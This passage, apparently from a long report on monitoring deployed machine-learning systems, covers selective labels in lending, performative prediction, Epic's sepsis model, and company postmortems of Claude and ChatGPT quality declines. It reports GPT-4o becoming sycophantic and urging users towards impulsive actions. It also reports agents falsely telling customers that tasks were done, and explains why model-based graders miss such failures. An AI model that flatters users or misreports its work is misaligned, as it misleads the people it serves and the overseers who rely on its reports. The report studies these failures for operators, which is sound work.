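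Part of the error may have come from purchasing managers rather than the algorithm. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a US district court allowed investors to sue as a class. The investors allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors. No court has ruled on whether that is true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists the trial for September 2027.

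The filings are therefore good evidence of label delay, but they don't describe how Zillow monitored its models, so they are poor evidence that monitoring failed. They also show the limits of an early estimate. In November Zillow expected another $240 million to $265 million of write-downs in the fourth quarter, but resale prices were better than it had assumed and the write-downs came to $93 million. Valuing unsold homes also requires a price forecast, so the estimate depended on the same kind of prediction that had just failed.

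### Applicants whose outcome nobody sees

Zillow learned the resale price of nearly every house it bought, but not what it would have earned on the houses it failed to buy. A lender likewise doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, because they never received a loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, since the decision determines which cases get a label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from diagnostic testing, hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

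Suppose a lender's model decides on 10,000 applications, including 1,000 from people with short credit histories, who were rare in its training data. A decision is correct if the model accepts an applicant who repays or refuses one who would have defaulted.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 7,000 | 100 | 7,100 |
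| Accepted and repaid | 6,650 | 95 | 6,745 |
| Refused | 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 800 | 810 | 1,610 |
| Accuracy the lender can measure | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy over all applicants | 87% | 18.5% | 80% |

The model is wrong about more than four-fifths of the applicants with short histories, yet the lender measures 95% accuracy for them. Checking each slice separately does not help, because labels are missing within the slice too. The lender could raise this measured accuracy by accepting only the safest applicants.

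Measures of fairness have the same fault. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the naive approach of comparing groups using only the people a decision-maker accepted. Here, accepted people in both groups repay at the same rate. But among people who would have repaid, the model rejects 90% of those with short histories and 11% of those with long histories.

From its own records, the lender can tell only that overall accuracy is between 67% (if all 2,900 refused applicants would have repaid) and 96% (if all of them would have defaulted). For applicants with short histories, the range is 9.5% to 99.5%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can determine the average loss in this situation without further assumptions.

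Lenders commonly assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with similar records, and they call the resulting method reject inference. In its crudest form, it takes the 95% repayment rate among accepted applicants in each group and applies it to the refused applicants in that group. That gives 855 good borrowers among the refused applicants with short histories, close to the true 810, but 1,900 among those with long histories, where the true number is 800. A better version would use every field on the application form, but it would still have to extrapolate, because a model with a fixed cut-off accepts nobody who scores below it.

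Importance weighting has the same problem, since there may be no similar accepted cases to count more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant to the decision. They suggest filling in some of the missing labels in cases where human experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would copy any mistake they share into the labels.

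Disagreement between decision-makers can supply outcomes that would otherwise be missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer might accept an applicant whom another would refuse. If applications reach officers at random, the lender can learn from the lenient officers' records what happens to people the strict ones would turn away. Replacing all the officers with a single model removes this evidence, so a lender that automates its decisions may find them harder to evaluate than before.

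The problem gets worse if the lender retrains on the applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the retrained model can be arbitrarily far from the right one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Medical predictions are often meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Sepsis, for example, is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff respond and prevent 200 of those cases. The hospital's records now contain 100 correct alerts and 900 apparent false alarms, a precision of 10%. Preventing more cases lowers the measured precision, which would have been 30% if staff had ignored every alert.

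Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this general problem performative prediction. They defined the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as

PR(θ) = E[l(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case together with its outcome, l is the loss, and E is the expected value. The only difference from ordinary risk is that the distribution D depends on θ, so deploying a different model produces different cases or outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this as a distribution shift in response to deployment.

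People's responses to a prediction can make it less accurate or more accurate. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that traffic forecasts can defeat themselves because drivers avoid the roads forecast to be busy. House-price estimates may partly confirm themselves. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives Zillow's published estimates as an example of predictions that affect sale prices. To the extent that buyers rely on such an estimate, the sale price is no longer an independent check on it.

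A self-confirming prediction can be both accurate and harmful. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die regardless of treatment, so doctors stop treating them intensively. If the patients die, the model scores well, even if treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses such cases and proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision-making. If 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% fell ill before doctors saw the predictions, and 20% still do, acting on the predictions has not changed how often that group falls ill.

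When a hospital introduces a model to prevent an illness, steady calibration may mean that nobody is benefiting from it. A fall in calibration may mean that the model is working, or that the patients have changed and the model is failing, and accuracy figures alone can't show which.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) concludes from theory that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events towards a particular outcome. For a hospital, the useful quantity is the difference between what happens with the alerts and what would have happened without them.

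### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, which makes electronic health record software, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

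At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues used, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model caught. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients, only 183 (7%) triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

It is unclear from that last figure how much information the model added to what the doctors already had. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and those orders go into the patient's record. A model that uses the record can then give the patient a higher risk score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis hours later, the score counts as a successful early prediction.

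Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted predictions up to the moment a patient met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after staff had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics or fluids.

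The study is strong evidence that the model gave Michigan's doctors little useful warning, but weaker evidence of why. Removing the later predictions leaves only those made earlier in the illness, when sepsis is harder to detect even for a model that doesn't use doctors' orders as input. Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of this version.

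Some of that range may come from the scoring method. The model produces many predictions during a patient's stay, and evaluators often keep only the highest one. According to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, evaluators typically use predictions from a fixed window before the onset of sepsis. A window that ends at onset can include hours when doctors were already treating the patient.

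Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, whereas the second combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

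This is a large improvement, and the 2021 results are no longer a fair way to judge Epic's current product. But the study also found big differences between institutions, and the model raised many alerts, of which only a small share were correct. A small share is hard to avoid when a condition is rare. If 5% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others will raise 400 correct alerts and 1,425 false ones.

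A high AUROC also doesn't show whether the new version warns doctors before they suspect sepsis. Its inputs include drugs given and procedures performed, so its predictions could still reflect suspicions they already have. Finding out requires repeating the check that Kamran and colleagues made on the first version.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

Delay is the easiest of these problems to reduce. An operator can group results by the date of the decision and show how many are still missing. At Zillow, this would have shown that almost all the results for homes bought in September were missing. An operator can also limit growth until enough outcomes have arrived, which costs revenue but needn't harm anyone.

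A hospital can learn what happens without an alert by randomly withholding alerts for a small share of high-risk patients, while the model still calculates every score. Comparing the two groups shows how often the model was right and whether the alerts helped. In the example with 1,000 alerts, 30% of patients whose alerts were withheld would develop sepsis, compared with 10% of those whose alerts were sent. About 60 patients in each group would be enough to detect that difference, by the same sample-size formula as for the insurer's claims. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 patients in each group.

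If the alerts work, a hospital that withholds them is deliberately keeping a warning from patients who need it, and some may die as a result. This ethical objection is strongest for a model with good evidence behind it and much weaker for one like Epic's first version, where nobody could be confident that the alerts did more good than harm. Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by running a new model silently before launch, or by introducing it on different wards at different times in random order. But both approaches allow a comparison only around the launch, so they can't reveal a failure that begins two years later.

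A lender can accept some of the applicants its model would refuse. If it lent to a random 100 of the 900 refused applicants with short histories, about 90 would repay and about ten would default, and the lender would discover that its model was badly wrong about the group. Accepting a few applicants at every score level would include members of an unfamiliar group even if the model had wrongly scored them far below the cut-off. Lenders may prefer to accept only applicants just below the cut-off because this costs less per loan, but they could then miss such a group entirely.

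Lending to people who are likely to default can also harm them by leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record. Random acceptance treats identical applicants differently, which many people would consider unfair, although it is hardly fairer to refuse creditworthy people indefinitely because nobody has checked whether they would repay. The objection to randomizing is far more serious for bail, because a random release could expose a third party to violence, and that person never agreed to take part in the experiment.

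The insurer doesn't need such experiments, because the sample of claims its adjusters decide from scratch can include refused ones. Refusing a claim doesn't change the policy's wording or the facts of the damage, which mainly determine whether the policy covers it.

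## How Claude and ChatGPT got worse while their quality checks passed

An insurer can pay adjusters to decide a claim again, but a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people can rarely check its answers this way, because many requests have no single right answer and the company may not be free to read the conversations. It relies instead on fixed sets of test questions (evaluations, or "evals"), trials with small groups of users, its staff's experience with the product, and complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of three periods when such checks passed while the product got worse. Each time, the decline began with changes the company had made itself.

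### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software that runs its Claude models.

One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. These requests got worse answers, for reasons that Anthropic does not explain. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

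Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the server that had answered the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 800, go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server afresh for every request, about 550 users would be affected, most of them only once or twice. If it kept each user on one server, eight users would get the wrong server all 100 times and the other 992 would notice nothing. The overall rate is 0.8% in both cases. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, so some users were affected much more than others, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

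Anthropic introduced another bug on August 25, when it installed a faulty configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

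The remaining bug had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its models sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on TPUs. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32 bits for speed. In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. A 32-bit step sets the cut-off at 0.4012, but a 16-bit step rounds the token's probability down to 0.4004 and discards it. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround.

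In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers released new code that dealt with the rounding itself and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been masking a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the likeliest tokens. Approximate top-k was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together) and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations ran before or after top-k and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They have since switched to exact top-k.

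Anthropic normally checks its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers, and releases to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a stray character breaks a program, Claude may read the error message and fix the program, and a test that scores only the finished program will record a success.

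The evaluations were also noisy. If misrouted requests failed ten percentage points more often than others, overall accuracy would fall by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted and by 1.6 points at the peak. By the formula used for the insurer's claims, reliably detecting even the larger drop from a starting accuracy of 90% would take about 5,900 test questions in each period. Anthropic's remedies include running evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, so some of the earlier tests may not have passed through the faulty router at all.

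Users' complaints revealed the problem slowly. The first ones, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing. Its privacy rules, which most users would probably want, also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that people were complaining about.

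Anthropic's public explanation also came in pieces. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early Anthropic notice about a problem with Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, added Opus 3 to the incident on September 12 and closed the incident on September 17. Anthropic began releasing a fix for the misrouting on September 4, 30 days after the bug appeared. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service by September 16, but had not fully reached Amazon's when Anthropic published its account.

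All three failures seem to have been detectable but unmonitored. Counting the short requests that reached the long-context servers would have exposed the misrouting. A test for unexpected characters, which Anthropic has since added, could have caught the stray Thai characters. Comparing the approximate search with an exact one would have exposed the compiler fault, but only if someone had happened to test the right batch sizes.

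### Anthropic, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected, so anyone who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium had produced slightly worse results with much less waiting. Anthropic explained the change to users inside the product, but they soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find,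 and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this among the problems that Anthropic's evaluations missed. That seems wrong, because the evaluations showed a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind it.

The second change, on March 26, did contain a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made its earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing a long history for every request, Anthropic keeps a processed copy, called a cache, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. The new code was for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, whose cache would already be gone. It was supposed to remove old reasoning from the history once, to make the session cheaper and faster to resume, and then go back to keeping everything.

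Instead, it removed old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. This probably left a trace in the company's operational data, such as a rise in cache misses, but it might have been hard to see among all the healthy sessions.

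This bug got through several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, which a quick automated test won't reproduce unless it simulates the pause. It also arose from the interaction of Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, so a reviewer who looked at only part of the code could easily miss it.

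Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the changes contained a bug and doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms about sound code.

Staff missed the bug in their own use of Claude Code for a different reason. Their version differed slightly from the public one, and an internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the external version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on April 10, 15 days after the bug appeared.

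The third change added one line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

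InfoQ calls this a 3% drop in quality, which is more than the result can support. The figure comes from one evaluation in a larger set, and in a large enough set, one will show a drop by chance. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or their margins of error.

The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

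According to InfoQ, one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, did measure the decline by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited code towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic describes. Laurenzo's method could also detect changes in how Claude worked that a score for the finished code would miss.

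### OpenAI, April 2025

Between April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, though this was not a bug in the usual sense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

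The likely cause lay in a stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the training program scores them, and it then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which in simplified form gives

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is a signal, such as whether the reply is correct or safe, and each w is its weight. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering reply scores 0.5 higher on user feedback. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.16 to 0.10. At 30%, the flattering one wins by 0.15 to 0.14.

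OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its tentative explanation is that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on stored test questions before release, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

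OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, about three days after the release began, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A later, mostly harmless case was similar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained them to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for that personality favoured replies with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Users and employees noticed the habit, but no evaluation score fell sharply. In November 2025 OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

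The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. Breaking the count down by personality led OpenAI to the cause. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, and GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause.

### Faults in the system and faults in the metric

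The table shows the time from the start of each release to the first fix or, for OpenAI, to the end of the rollback.

| Fault | What it affected | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | 30 |
| Stray characters | Some requests on TPU servers | 8 |
| Wrong token search | Some batch sizes and configurations | About 9 |
| Lower default effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 |
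| Lost reasoning | Sessions that had been idle for an hour | 15 |
| Length limit | Claude Code users generally | 4 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | About 5 |

Ordinary errors get attention much sooner. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the company posted a notice six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The misrouting bug affected more than 10% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but those requests still returned answers, so they did not count as errors.

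All three failures followed changes the companies made, rather than a textbook shift in user inputs. In Anthropic's two cases, people kept asking for much the same things, but changes to the system damaged the answers under particular conditions. The model may still have received unfamiliar input, since a conversation with most of its reasoning deleted is unusual, but the cause was inside the system, as with the rebuilt search index that went unnoticed for 11 days. OpenAI changed the model itself, and the fault scored well on the company's metrics.

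The two companies therefore needed different remedies. Anthropic could have found its bugs with larger or better-targeted tests, such as an evaluation that left a session idle for an hour. A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI, because if people prefer flattering answers when they first see them, asking more people only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly or be more willing to trust its testers.

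A fourth investigation comes closer to a real shift in use. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse, but the company's main product metrics and its staff's own use didn't show it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, describes how a dedicated group worked full-time for a week and found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug in how the system constrained the model's choice of tokens produced sequences that were out-of-distribution for the model, which then sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

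People had also changed how they used Codex. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more outside tools. A larger share of the work was therefore work that the agent did less well, which is subpopulation shift, although OpenAI's own features had encouraged some of the change.

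### Which failures become public

Companies choose whether to publish accounts like these, and are most likely to do so when many customers have complained and engineers have found and fixed the cause. Like Bajaj's collection of public incidents, the accounts leave out faults that nobody noticed and many that monitoring caught early. Programmers are also unusually good at noticing a decline, because they watch the tool work and can see whether their code runs. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later. Three published cases therefore can't show how often such failures happen, or whether Anthropic and OpenAI have more of them than companies that publish nothing.

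Complaints are a noisy measurement too. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, said that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, and the Codex investigation found much less than many users had suspected. This is one reason companies discount them. The published accounts also can't establish the companies' motives. Anthropic has said repeatedly that it never degrades its models on purpose, but one commenter suspected that it deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten users' waits.

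There is less public evidence of similar faults from the second half of 2026. In August, ChatGPT subscribers reported that the service was answering them with a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, when they had selected GPT-5.6 Sol. One user posted a log entry from August 23 in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The entry showed both the model requested and the smaller one that answered, and the user said no notice had appeared. The same user found that routing was back to normal on August 26.

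In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a user said that ChatGPT had still labelled the smaller model's answers as coming from 5.6 Sol. Someone apparently from OpenAI's staff replied that the team had worked on a fix, and that the company may limit access to some models because of account activity, so some of the downgrades may have been deliberate.

Later status notices give even less information. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from October 27, opened by saying that OpenAI was investigating a potential issue, and gave no cause. "Degraded performance" in such a notice doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from November 27, concerned requests that returned errors, and Anthropic deployed a fix six minutes after its first notice.

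## Why model-based graders and agents' own reports miss failures

Test questions and complaints cover only part of what a language model does in live use, so many operators also have a second model grade its answers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run AI agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out tasks through actions such as editing files or updating a booking. Of these teams, 52% used a model as a grader and 74% had people check outputs.

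### From graded answers to a line on a chart

Software samples answers and sends each one to the grading model with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must do. The grader returns a pass/fail verdict or a score, and the dashboard plots the average. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Meta for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Each grader checks one thing, such as whether the agent invented a fact or skipped a step in the business's procedure. Fixed rules then combine the verdicts into one of seven outcomes for the whole conversation.

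Luo and Gao also give a formula for what such a line measures. Let p be the true share of wrong answers, s the share of wrong answers that the grader flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged answers is

f + (s − f) × p

If s − f is 1, the line shows the true error rate. If it is 0, the line stays at f no matter how many answers are wrong.

Suppose the insurer has a language model write 100,000 replies a month to questions about coverage, 1,000 of them about the new policy. The model applies the old policies' water damage exclusions to the new one and gets 600 of those 1,000 replies wrong. A grader that misses 10% of wrong answers and flags 5% of right ones would flag 540 of the wrong replies and 20 of the right ones. A chart for the new policy alone would show 56% of replies flagged, which would be hard to overlook.

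That calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the model's. If the grader makes the same mistake about water damage, it will pass nearly all 600 wrong replies. It may also flag correct replies, and then an update that corrected the model would lower the model's score.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random. In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated. More accurate models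 had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

People taking the test separately would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that are right count as agreeing on an error. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a grader that picks the same wrong answer as the model will mark it correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

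In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them on a multiple-choice version of the test, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

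An operator might hope to solve this with a panel of graders from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

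n = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one pair. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

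Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. A test on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar figure of 2.0 effective judges.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these three studies, but the mistakes they still make may overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of grader and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors, even when each vendor's more capable model did the grading. The data could not establish whether the cause was shared training or something else, such as all the graders reading the rubric too literally.

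### A new grader changes the scale

Luo and Gao point out that a change to a grader, or to the rules that combine verdicts, can move the reported figure even when the conversations are the same. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and the grader flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The dashboard shows 13.5% of answers flagged. The grader's supplier then updates it without notice, and the new version flags only 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The flagged share falls to 7.8%, which looks like an improvement. If the true error rate had doubled to 20% in the same month, the dashboard would show 13.6%, and the operator would see almost no change.

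A larger grader isn't always more accurate. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model rate the same 1,600 news summaries. The average correlation with experts' ratings rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but it fell from 0.41 to 0.32 between the second size and the third. Narayanan attributes the drop to sensitivity to prompt wording. Luo and Gao recommend measuring s − f again after any change to the grader, the product, the traffic or the guidelines, but an operator can do this only if it learns of the change.

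### Tasks that agents report as done

An agent usually ends its work with a message or a status code. If a dashboard counts the task as complete based only on that report, no grader has checked the work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which customer-service agents from eight model families dealt with simulated customers. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of the failed runs ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done, for example that a refund had gone through. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. That is only 15 runs in one kind of task, so something other than the checking may explain the difference. Across all runs, successful or not, 6% ended with such a false claim.

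Advani then tested whether five models, acting as judges, could identify the false successes from the transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.64, not far above guessing, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it. The judges rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete, whatever the outcome. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83. Reviewing the 10% of runs that this classifier ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But Advani had trained the classifier on labelled runs of the same kind, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

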